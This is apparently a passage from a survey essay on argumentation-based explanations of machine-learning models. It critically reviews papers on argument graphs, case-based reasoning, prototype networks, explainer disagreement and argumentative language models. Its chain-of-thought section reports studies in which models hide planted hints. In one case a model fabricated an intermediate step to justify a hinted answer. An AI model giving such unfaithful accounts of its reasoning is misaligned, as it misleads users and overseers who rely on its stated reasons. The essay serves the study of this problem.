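Vilone and Longo trained a network with two hidden layers on each of five datasets and compared their argument graphs with decision trees built by C4.5, a standard algorithm. The table shows the graph's figure before the slash and the tree's after it. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate agrees with the network, and correctness is the share on which it gives the true class. Overlap is the average share of inputs to which both rules in a pair apply, and it is always 0 for the trees.

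| What the network predicts | Fidelity | Correctness | Number of rules | Conditions per rule | Overlap in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.81 | 294 / 4,064 | 11.8 / 13.6 | 0.90 |
| Copyist of a medieval Bible (Avila) | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.12 | 139 / 1,614 | 9.0 / 11.4 | 0.64 |
| Credit card default | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 491 / 686 | 7.0 / 12.1 | 0.87 |
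| Outcome of a hotel booking | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 151 / 6,041 | 32.3 / 15.8 | 0.99 |
| Online purchase | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 108 / 52 | 2.0 / 6.3 | 0.15 |

The trees are more faithful on four datasets and equally faithful on the fifth. On the hotel data, the graph disagrees with the network about almost half the bookings, so it cannot explain those predictions. The correctness scores are less reliable. The network for the Avila data was right at least 91% of the time, so a tree that agreed with it on 59% of the same inputs must be right on at least half of them, but the tree's correctness score is 12%.

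The trees also have higher robustness scores, but the paper's formula measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, so a higher score would mean less robustness.

Vilone and Longo conclude that the graphs are less faithful but simpler, and therefore more comprehensible, because they usually contain fewer rules. This is doubtful for explanations of a single prediction. A tree applies exactly one rule to each case. In the Adult graph, any two rules both apply to 90% of people on average, so a typical person meets the conditions of about 260 of the 294 rules. Explaining that person's result would involve the conflicts among all of those rules, while the tree's explanation would be a single path of about 14 conditions.

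Vilone and Longo also argue that other rule-extraction methods cannot support richer reasoning because they cannot handle inconsistent rules. This is convincing for exceptions. The loan rule is naturally stated as "Approve anyone with an income, unless they have neither savings nor a guarantor", and the attack marks the exception. Mutual attacks between partly overlapping rules are less informative. As with the sample-based reasons about the platypus, such a conflict shows that the extracted rules are too coarse, not that the network weighed two considerations.

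The categoriser also limits the role of defence. It gives an unattacked rule a strength of 1 and every attacked rule a lower strength. So if any applicable rule is unattacked, the number of unattacked applicable rules for each class decides the outcome, and attacked rules are ignored even if other rules have successfully defended them.

### The same tree as a graph

An argument graph derived from a decision tree can be exactly as faithful as the tree. In *A novel structured argumentation framework for improved explainability of classification tasks*, Rizzo and Longo (2023) turn each branch of a decision tree into an argument with one condition. If the branch ends in a decision, that decision is the argument's conclusion. The other arguments have no conclusion but can attack other arguments. Under the grounded extension, the graph classifies every input as the tree does.

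They then shrink the graph without changing its output. One operation deletes an attacker that has no conclusion and adds the negation of its condition to each argument it attacked. Another merges arguments with the same conclusion, attackers and targets, and joins their conditions with OR. On a dataset of car evaluations, trees with about 27 nodes became graphs with about nine arguments and nine attacks. On a dataset of heart attack patients, trees with 15 nodes became graphs with three or four arguments and about one attack.

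These graphs are small partly because conditions inside the arguments replace attacks between them. Replacing every attack this way would reduce the graph for the loan rule to a single argument for approval, "income AND (savings OR a guarantor)". Rizzo and Longo find that neither graphs nor trees are clearly smaller. They prefer the graph because an expert can add arguments and attacks anywhere, whereas a tree restricts where new knowledge can go. That is a good reason to use a graph as a classifier, but once an expert has corrected the graph, it no longer describes the original model.

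Vilone and Longo's graphs thus have low fidelity because of how they extract the rules and settle conflicts, not because they use a graph. Translating their C4.5 tree for the Adult data would give a graph with a fidelity of 0.99. But that tree has 4,064 rules, and Rizzo and Longo only tested trees with at most six levels.

### Random forests

A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the class. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, translate the forest itself instead of training a surrogate. Their graph has three layers:

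- The bottom layer has an argument for each value or range of values that the trees can distinguish. Arguments about the same feature attack one another, so only one can be accepted.
- The middle layer has an argument for each rule in each tree. Feature values attack the rules they contradict, which leaves one active rule per tree.
- The top layer has an argument for each class. Each rule supports its own class and attacks the others.

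A class is accepted if its accepted supporters outnumber its accepted attackers. With two classes, this is a majority vote, so the graph reproduces the forest exactly. Potyka and colleagues state the result for any number of classes, but it can fail with three. If seven trees split their votes 3–2–2, the forest chooses the class with three votes. In the graph, that class has three supporters and four attackers, so it is rejected.

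Finding sufficient reasons for a forest's output is computationally hard, so Potyka and colleagues also look for "almost sufficient" and "almost necessary" reasons. A set of feature values is δ-sufficient for a class if a proportion δ of the inputs with those values are assigned that class, excluding tied votes. It is δ-necessary if a proportion δ of the inputs in the class have those values. Under the loan rule, income is 0.75-sufficient for approval, because three of the four applicants with an income get the loan, and 1-necessary, because every approved applicant has an income. Savings are 0.5-sufficient and 0.67-necessary. When there are no ties, the sufficiency figure equals v(S), the average that SHAP uses to calculate its scores.

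Potyka and colleagues estimate these proportions by representing the forest as a Markov network, a probability model that multiplies many small factors, and drawing random samples from it. For a forest trained to recognise poisonous mushrooms, a foul odour was 0.99-sufficient for "poisonous", and the absence of one was 0.98-necessary for "edible". The sampling weights every combination of feature values equally, including those no real mushroom has, so the figures describe the forest and not the risk of eating a mushroom. The Markov network is built directly from the trees and uses the correct voting rule. The calculations do not need the argument graph that inspired the method.

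### Past cases as arguments

Čyras, Satoh and Toni proposed abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR) in 2016, with legal precedent in mind. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, set out the rules. In the simplest version, a case is a set of features with one of two outcomes, and one outcome is the default. The graph contains the past cases, the new case and a "default argument", which has no features and the default outcome. There are two sources of attacks:

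- A past case attacks another past case, or the default argument, if it has the opposite outcome and all the other's features plus at least one more. If a third case with the attacker's outcome lies between the two, only that closer case attacks.
- The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, because that precedent does not apply.

The new case gets the default outcome if the default argument is in the grounded extension, and the other outcome if it is not.

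Suppose a lender refuses loans by default and has four applications on file:

| Past application | Features | Outcome | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income, savings | Approved | Default argument |
| 2 | Income, guarantor | Approved | Default argument |
| 3 | Income, savings, unpaid debt | Refused | Application 1 |
| 4 | Income, savings, unpaid debt, guarantor | Approved | Application 3 |

A new applicant has an income, savings and an unpaid debt, and owns a home. The new case attacks applications 2 and 4, because this applicant has no guarantor. The only attacker of application 3 is therefore defeated, so application 3 is accepted and defeats application 1. Nothing is left to defeat the default argument, so the lender refuses the loan.

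A dispute tree turns this into an explanation of the refusal. The opponent objects that the lender approved someone with an income and savings. The proponent replies that the lender refused someone who also had an unpaid debt. The opponent can then point out that application 4 succeeded despite a debt, and the proponent answers that that applicant had a guarantor and the new one does not.

A nearest-neighbour method would compare the cases by counting the facts on which they differ. Application 3 differs from the new case on one fact, applications 1 and 4 on two each, and application 2 on four. The lender would approve the loan if it followed the majority of the three nearest cases, two of which were approved, but refuse it if it followed only the nearest. Either explanation would show similar applicants and their outcomes, but not that the debt separates application 3 from application 1,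 or that application 4 depended on a guarantor.

The two methods are still closely related. Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)*, note that if all the nearest past cases have the same outcome, AA-CBR gives the new case that outcome too. A past case is "nearest" if it applies to the new case and no more specific past case does. Application 3 is the only nearest case here, so it settles the outcome. AA-CBR is thus a kind of nearest-neighbour method that compares sets of features instead of distances, and its graph also shows why other past cases do not decide the outcome.

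Čyras and colleagues class AA-CBR explanations as intrinsic because the method computes its decisions from the graph itself. If the past outcomes were a neural network's predictions, the graph would be a surrogate for the network, and someone would have to test its fidelity.

### When precedents conflict

AA-CBR settles conflicts by specificity, which a sample-based list of sufficient reasons does not do. But this method can leave out what people consider important. In an example by Gould and colleagues, one past patient who exercised and ate well was in good health, and another who had an infection was in poor health. The default is poor health. AA-CBR predicts good health for a new patient who exercises, eats well and has an infection. The infection case cannot attack the healthy case because it does not include all of the healthy case's features. It also does not support the default argument,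 although both have the outcome of poor health.

Simply ranking infection and sleep above exercise and diet corrects this prediction but can make others wrong. A third past patient slept well and was in good health. With the new ranking, the model predicts poor health for someone who exercises and sleeps well, although the records link both features only to good health. Gould and colleagues therefore developed a version that applies users' preferences one after another. They report that it outperformed other interpretable models on data from a clinical trial of patients with brain tumours. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) instead adds supports between cases, then converts them into further attacks before computing the grounded extension.

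The basic method also doesn't account for which outcome a feature favours. Suppose the lender once approved someone with an income and an unpaid debt, and has no other records. An applicant with an income and no debt would be refused, because the precedent includes a debt that this applicant lacks. A lawyer would argue that the new applicant has a stronger case. Paulino-Passos and Toni met this problem with 32 American trade-secret cases. They solved it by adding a copy of each case for every way of removing some or all of the losing side's factors, so a case with ten such factors becomes 1,024 cases.

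They also show that the order of decisions can matter. Suppose courts have convicted one person of homicide and another of defamation, but have acquitted someone who killed in self-defence and someone whose defamatory statement was true. AA-CBR acquits a defendant who committed both acts and has both defences. But suppose a court first hears the case of someone who committed both acts and can only plead self-defence. AA-CBR predicts a conviction, and the court convicts. Although the decision matches the prediction, adding it to the past cases changes the outcome for the defendant with both defences. The new conviction attacks the self-defence precedent, so AA-CBR now convicts that defendant too. In the trade-secret study, a lawyer could exploit this by choosing which case to bring first. Paulino-Passos and Toni prevent it by adding a case only if its outcome differs from what AA-CBR predicts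 using the existing cases.

All these versions need features that can be compared. For numerical data such as age, *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) takes the features from the splits of a decision tree. For images, *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) combines AA-CBR with slot attention, a neural method that separates an image into objects.

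### Image prototypes that attack and support

Prototype networks compare parts of an image with parts of training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, in which each class has its own prototypes, such as the beak or wing of a particular bird. To score each class, the network adds up the weighted similarities between the image and the prototypes. The explanation shows which parts of the image look like which parts of the training images.

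*ProtoArgNet* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2025) adds reasons against a class. The network combines prototypes into one "super-prototype" per class, which marks image regions that support the class in green and regions that attack it in red. In one example, an image of a sparrow with its tail painted black, the head still supported the correct species but the tail counted against it. The layers that combine the prototypes work like a multilayer perceptron, so they can be compressed with SpArX and presented as a QBAF.

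The table compares ProtoArgNet with ProtoPNet and seven later prototype networks. A prototype counts as active if its similarity to some part of the image passes a threshold.

| | Birds | Cars | Brain scans | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy: best of the seven | 83.6% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy: ProtoArgNet | 85.4% | 89.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
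| Active prototypes per image: ProtoPNet | 1,148 | 1,059 | – | – |
| Active prototypes per image: fewest of the seven | 95 | 71 | – | – |
| Active prototypes per image: ProtoArgNet | 25 | 8 | – | – |

The gains in accuracy on real images are modest, and they do not come from the argument graph, which represents layers the network already has. Replacing these layers with a simple fixed classifier lowers accuracy on birds from 85.4% to 83.5%, and removing the super-prototypes lowers it to 81.9%. Compressing the network from 400 hidden units to 80 does not change accuracy on birds, and with 24 units it is still 85.1%.

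The explanations are smaller because ProtoArgNet is designed to allow at most one active prototype in each cell of a 7 × 7 grid. The count also leaves out the attacks and supports between arguments, and the graph for a single class has about 600 of these with 25 active prototypes and 24 hidden units. The coloured image is much easier to read, but it shows only the total effect of each region, like a feature attribution.

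The largest difference is on the shapes, where the network has to detect a triangle and a circle at opposite ends of the same row. The other networks do no better than chance. Ayoobi and colleagues attribute their network's success to the super-prototypes, which they say capture spatial relations. But their equations process each position separately and add the results, and such a sum cannot represent a condition that depends on two positions at once. The earlier convolutional layers, which can combine information from across the image, must therefore capture at least part of these relations, and the argument graph does not include those layers.

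## When explanation methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different answers for the same prediction. Argumentation can complement these methods by helping to resolve such disagreements. The arguments are then about the explanations or the models behind them, and an argumentation semantics determines which explanations or models to use.

### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one explanation method to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) often found that the results disagreed. *Position* (2026) attributes the 84% to "a large practitioner study", but the figure comes from these 25 interviews.

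Almost all the interviewees accepted that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. They said two methods disagreed when they picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

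They then compared six methods on four datasets, which contained criminal defendants (COMPAS), German credit applicants, news articles and photographs. Two of the methods were LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores for any model. The other four use gradients:

- The plain gradient measures how fast the output changes with each feature.
- Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value.
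- SmoothGrad averages the gradients over slightly altered copies of the input.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two inputs.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. For the news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

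Some of these measures are easy to misread. COMPAS has seven features here, so any two lists of five share at least three, and feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Rank agreement, by contrast, can be low even when two lists are similar. The lists A, B, C, D, E and B, C, D, E, A contain the same features in nearly the same order, but their rank agreement is 0 because no feature has the same position in both.

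In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7.0%. Their main reasons were the theory behind a method or how recent it was (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as fidelity. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation can look wrong when it correctly shows a fault in the model.

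### Different answers to different questions

Sarpong and Commey reply that many of these methods "compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed". The single-neuron version of the loan rule from the section on neural networks shows what they mean. For an applicant with an income and a guarantor but no savings, two of the methods give these scores:

| Method | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
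|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Gradient × input | 0.79 | 0 | 0.39 |

The gradient shows that savings would raise this applicant's score. Gradient × input shows that savings contribute nothing to the present score, because the applicant has none. Both are correct, so we can't resolve the disagreement by deciding which one is right.

The results of Krishna and colleagues fit this reply well. On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs strongly disagreed. For logistic regression, one of the models they tested, the agreement within each pair follows from the formulas. The gradient always points in the direction of the model's weights, so averaging it over altered copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, leaves the ranking unchanged. If the reference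 input is all zeros, integrated gradients gives the same ranking as gradient × input.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) also attributes the disagreement to methods having different goals. It treats eight methods, including LIME, SHAP and the four based on gradients, as ways of approximating a model near one input, and uses this to choose among them. *GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement as differences caused by how methods hide features or handle interactions, and searches for regions of the data where explanations agree. In the loan example, one such region contains everyone with both an income and a guarantor. They all get the loan, so any method that compares only these applicants gives savings a score of 0.

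We can settle some disagreements between explanations by testing a definite statement against the model. A data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Both scores may be correct, because choosing a method means choosing which question to ask. But "this applicant would have got the loan without the bankruptcy" is either true or false of the model, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

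Sarpong and Commey propose three checks before treating a disagreement as substantive. The methods should explain the same output in terms of the same features, define a feature's absence in the same way, and have no large approximation error. Two methods can pass all three checks and still measure different things. For example, suppose absence means that the applicant lacks the fact. For the applicant with all three facts, savings then have a removal score of 0 and a Shapley score of 0.167, because only the Shapley score includes cases where the guarantor is missing too.

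### Choosing an explainer by argument

Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou (2023), in *Clash of the Explainers*, use argumentation to choose a method. In their example, an estate agency estimates house prices with a machine-learning model, and a seller wants to know why the estimate is lower than expected. The agency can answer with LIME or with a counterfactual. Five rules generate the arguments:

1. Use an explainer that gives short explanations.
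2. Do not use an explainer that is expensive to run.
3. Use an explainer that is trustworthy.
4. A stable explainer is trustworthy.
5. An explainer that someone can manipulate into giving misleading explanations is not trustworthy.

Arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other, and preferences determine which attacks succeed. Here the amount of computation matters more than brevity, trustworthiness matters more than computation, and the risk of manipulation matters more than stability. The arguments rest on the facts that LIME and counterfactuals both give short explanations, that LIME needs little computation but is unstable and open to manipulation, and that counterfactuals need a lot of computation.

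Methnani and colleagues conclude that the agency should reject LIME and use a counterfactual, such as "the house would have reached the expected price if it had another balcony", but their own rules and facts favor LIME. The only rule against using an explainer concerns cost, and LIME is cheap, so nothing attacks the argument that LIME gives short explanations. Counterfactuals are also short, but they are expensive, and the cost outweighs the brevity. Trustworthiness could outweigh the cost, but no fact establishes that counterfactuals are stable.

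This mistake is easy to find because the rules are explicit, which supports choosing explainers this way. The example would work if it also stated that counterfactuals are stable and included a rule against untrustworthy explainers that outweighs brevity. But the stability of counterfactuals is doubtful. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that methods define a "minimal change" differently, and that even one method can return several counterfactuals for the same model and input.

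The best reason for giving a counterfactual is that it directly answers the seller's question of why the price was not higher. Methnani and colleagues make this point in their discussion, and they define a "human-friendly" explanation as both short and contrastive, but their rules cover only brevity.

Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou's later talk, *XAI is a Double-Edged Sword*, adds SHAP to the methods to choose from and uses a public dataset of Californian house prices. SHAP can also be manipulated, so the fifth rule counts against both SHAP and LIME.

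The arguments come from rules written by the system's designer, an assumed profile of the user, and published findings about the explainers. None of these concerns the particular house or how the model priced it, so the same rules and user profile would lead to the same method for every house. The arguments can therefore support the claim that a method suits the user, but they cannot show that its explanation describes the model accurately. The agency writes the rules, so it could favour a method that makes its estimates look good. Methnani and colleagues hope that publishing the rules would expose such a bias.

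They have not tested whether the system chooses well. The 2023 paper describes a theoretical implementation and leaves a prototype and a user study to future work. The talk reports no results either, and raises the question of whether anyone can measure the transparency such a system provides.

### Equally accurate models

Explanations can also conflict because the models differ, even if those models make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from deciding which method to trust for one model. In the earlier hiking example, a model that uses only vacations and one that uses only meetings would make the same predictions for all seven people but need different explanations.

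Model multiplicity occurs when several models are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same input. The models may differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2023) describes an unemployed 33-year-old loan applicant with a low credit rating. Two of the bank's models reject the application and a third accepts it.

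The usual remedy is a majority vote, which here rejects the loan. The applicant will then want to know what to change, and a counterfactual that works for one of the rejecting models may fail for the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore choose the decision and the advice together, in a process they call argumentative ensembling:

1. Each model makes a decision about the applicant and supplies one counterfactual that would reverse its own decision.
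2. Every model and every counterfactual becomes an argument. A model and its own counterfactual support each other.
3. Two models attack each other if their decisions differ. A model and a counterfactual attack each other if the proposed change would not reverse the model's decision.
4. Users can rank the models, for example by accuracy, simplicity or fairness. A counterfactual has the same rank as its model, and a lower-ranked argument cannot attack a higher-ranked one.
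5. A semantics determines which sets of arguments are acceptable together, and the method selects the largest. Its models give the decision and its counterfactuals give the advice.

### An example with three models

Suppose someone with an income but no savings or guarantor applies for a loan, and the lender has three models of equal accuracy and rank. All three output a refusal.

| Model | Approves applicants with | Its counterfactual | Models that would then approve |
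|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income and either savings or a guarantor | Get savings | A, B |
| B | Either savings or a guarantor | Get savings | A, B |
| C | Income and a guarantor | Find a guarantor | A, B, C |

Model C and the two proposals to get savings attack each other. A and B support these proposals, so neither model can be in the same set as C. The two acceptable sets are A and B with their counterfactuals, and C with its counterfactual. The first set is larger, so the method recommends that the applicant get savings.

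This is poor advice, since a guarantor would satisfy all three models and savings would satisfy only two. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) compares semantics using an example with the same attacks and supports. The method doesn't recommend a guarantor because it can select a counterfactual only together with its own model, and the counterfactuals for A and B fail under C. If the lender ranked C above A and B, the method would select C and recommend a guarantor.

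None of the counterfactuals in the table is false, since each is true of the model that produced it. The method does not decide which explanation is correct. It decides which models should count, and this can change the decision as well as the advice. Suppose A required an income and savings, B required an income and a guarantor, and C approved anyone with an income. A and B would both refuse the applicant but reject each other's advice, so each model would form a set with only its own counterfactual. The definition breaks such a tie at random, which gives the applicant a one-in-three chance of approval although two of the three models refuse. (In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues break ties in favour of the majority's decision.)

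In one example with five models, three refuse a loan and two approve it, but the method approves it without a tie, partly because some of the refusing models reject one another's advice. The ranking of the models also matters, because without it two of the refusing models would tie with the two that approve. The models' inconsistent advice is hard to defend as a reason to grant the loan, because it is not evidence that the applicant will repay.

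### Required properties and four semantics

Jiang and colleagues set out six properties and compare their method with two extensions of majority voting. Augmented ensembling keeps every counterfactual from the models in the majority, while robust ensembling keeps only those that work for every model in that majority. The table applies to yes-or-no decisions.

| Property | Augmented | Robust | Argumentative |
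|---|---|---|---|
| Selects at least one model and one counterfactual | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selects more than one model | If there are at least three | If there are at least three | Sometimes |
| Selected models all make the same decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision follows the majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selected counterfactuals work for all selected models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selects a counterfactual exactly when it selects its model | Yes | No | Yes |

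The argumentative column depends on the semantics, and the 2025 paper compares four:

- D-preferred sets are like preferred extensions, but a conflict can also pass through a support.
- Stable sets are stable extensions with the same wider notion of conflict.
- S-preferred sets must also be "safe", which means that they never attack and support the same argument.
- C-preferred sets must contain everything that their members support.

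Jiang and colleagues prove that in these graphs the stable sets are the same as the d-preferred sets, and the c-preferred sets are the same as the s-preferred sets, so only two distinct methods remain. The s-preferred method has the properties in the table. The d-preferred method guarantees only that the selected models agree and that the selected counterfactuals work for them. It can select two counterfactuals and no model, although in the experiments it almost always selected at least one of each.

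They also prove that the s-preferred method doesn't need supports if every counterfactual works for its own model. Each model and its counterfactual can then form a single argument in a graph that has only attacks. If all the models have equal rank, every attack is mutual, and the method finds the largest group of models that make the same decision and whose counterfactuals work for every model in the group. One could describe that search without mentioning arguments, but argumentation contributes more when the models have different ranks, because a low-ranked model can then be selected only if other models defend it.

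### Experimental results

Jiang and colleagues trained 150 small neural networks on each of three datasets and drew random groups of 10, 20 or 30 networks. The table gives the results for groups of 30. The HELOC dataset concerns loan applications, and the Credit dataset concerns the risk of lending to a person.

| | HELOC | COMPAS | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: majority vote | 71.8% | 85.9% | 71.0% |
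| Accuracy: argumentative, equal ranks | 71.6% | 86.2% | 68.3% |
| Accuracy: argumentative, ranked by accuracy | 72.9% | 86.5% | 71.1% |
| Augmented: selected models for which a counterfactual works | 62.0% | 53.0% | 72.7% |
| Robust: people who get no counterfactual | 41% | 56% | 70% |
| Argumentative, equal ranks: models selected | 45.6% | 30.8% | 55.1% |
| Argumentative, equal ranks: decisions that match the majority | 98.2% | 99.0% | 94.3% |

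Argumentative ensembling always found counterfactuals, and they all worked for every selected model. With equal ranks, it was about as accurate as a majority vote on HELOC and COMPAS but 2.7 percentage points less accurate on Credit.

Ranking the models by accuracy seems to solve this problem only because the decision is then always that of the top-ranked model. A model that ranks above all the others is always selected, and all the selected models make the same decision. The figures in that row are therefore the accuracy of the best single network in each group. Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks on the same test data they used to measure the result, but a lender would have to choose the best network before knowing how it performs on new applicants.

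The guarantee about counterfactuals is also weaker than it appears. On COMPAS, a counterfactual from augmented ensembling works on average for 53% of the models in the majority, or about half of all 30 models. A counterfactual from argumentative ensembling works for every selected model, but only 31% of the 30 are selected, and the experiments did not measure how it performs on the rest. If an applicant follows the advice and applies again, the method builds a new graph for the new case and may select different models, so the lender could still reject the second application.

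## Language models: written reasoning compared with argument graphs

In a chain of thought, a language model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and many people read those steps as its reasons. An argumentative language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a fixed rule called a gradual semantics calculates the answer from them. People can read and dispute the text in both cases, but a chain of thought has no fixed rule for getting from the text to the answer.

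### What a chain of thought leaves out

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought:

- Causal relevance: changing a step would affect the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated steps and not from an unstated motive.
- Completeness: the steps include every factor that was critical to the answer.
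- Soundness: the steps follow the standards of good reasoning. Barez and colleagues apply this requirement less strictly, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning.

In the usual test, researchers add a hint to the question, keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4.

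How often models acknowledge such hints varies widely. Earlier research found rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The measured rate also depends on how the chains of thought are judged, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

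Many of these models write a long private text, often called thinking, before the answer that the user sees. Using a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. On the same questions and models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of cases, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A user who sees only the answer can therefore get a less faithful account than the thinking text gives. Problems also arise without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models answered "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and gave reasoning to support each answer.

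In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that no short text can mention everything that influenced a network, so an explanation that omits a hint may only be incomplete. They replaced each chain that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the model had been relying on those chains. They also sampled more chains per question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the probability that the small model Gemma 3 4B would mention it at least once in 16 attempts was nearly 0.9. For two Llama models, the probability stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in metadata.

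These results show that a chain can influence an answer without mentioning the hint. They are little help to someone who receives a single chain and needs to know that the professor's opinion decided the answer. Barez and colleagues still consider chains useful for communication and monitoring, but want evidence of faithfulness before people rely on them as explanations. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought have methods or safety arguments that would fail if the chains were unfaithful. Among the medical papers, the figure was 14 out of 35.

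### Argumentative language models

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a language model to build a QBAF and leave the verdict to a formula. Given a claim, their method has three steps:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and an argument against each of these two, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
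2. In separate prompts, the model rates from 0% to 100% how compelling each argument is. These ratings become the base scores. The claim itself gets either a neutral base score of 0.5 or the model's own estimate.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the strength of the claim. The verdict is "true" if the strength is above 0.5, and otherwise "false".

Freedman and colleagues give the example of the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument, that the works were controversial, has a base score of 0.85. The attacking argument, that precise historical records are lacking, has a base score of 0.70. If the claim had a neutral base score of 0.5, its strength would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. They report a strength of 0.75, which implies that the model gave the claim a base score of about 0.71 and that the two arguments together added only about 0.04.

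The paper compares the method with asking the model for a true-or-false answer, asking it for a confidence score, and using a chain of thought. Its three datasets each contain 500 claims, half of them true, built from existing question sets on common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), multi-step reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medical exams (MedClaim). The models were Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini. The table shows accuracy averaged over these seven models.

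| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.4% | 66.4% | 60.4% |
| Confidence score | 72.4% | 65.4% | 59.1% |
| Chain of thought | 74.3% | 67.7% | 62.3% |
| Two arguments, neutral claim | 66.6% | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| Six arguments, neutral claim | 67.4% | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Two arguments, estimated claim | 73.6% | 66.1% | 58.1% |
| Six arguments, estimated claim | 72.9% | 65.3% | 58.0% |

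Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably with a chain of thought. This is roughly right for the versions with an estimated base score, although these score slightly lower on all three datasets. GPT-4o, a larger model tested only on MedClaim, reached 85% with either a direct question or a chain of thought, and 83% with two arguments and an estimated base score for the claim.

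With a neutral base score, the arguments alone decide the verdict, and accuracy is 6 to 8 percentage points lower than with chain of thought. Estimating the base score recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the results are then close to those from simply asking the model for a confidence score. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the model's direct opinion of the claim, for which the graph contains no reasons. If that opinion is 0.7, the attacking argument must be stronger than the supporting one by about 0.29 to change the verdict.

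### What the graph explains

The case for calling an argument graph faithful is that its verdict is a fixed function of the arguments, their relations and their base scores, so anyone with the graph can recalculate it. Freedman and colleagues compare this to a decision tree, whose rules faithfully explain its output. A chain of thought doesn't determine the answer in this way, since the model can write reasoning that supports one answer and then give another.

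The guarantee covers only how the graph leads to the verdict, not why the model wrote those arguments or chose those scores. Suppose two loan applicants differ only in their names, and the model rates "has a steady job" at 0.7 for one and 0.6 for the other. Each graph correctly explains its own verdict, but neither shows that the name made a difference. Similarly, a professor's opinion in the prompt could raise the score of every supporting argument without appearing in any of them. The hint test therefore applies to argumentative models too, but Freedman and colleagues' experiments measured accuracy, not the influence of hints.

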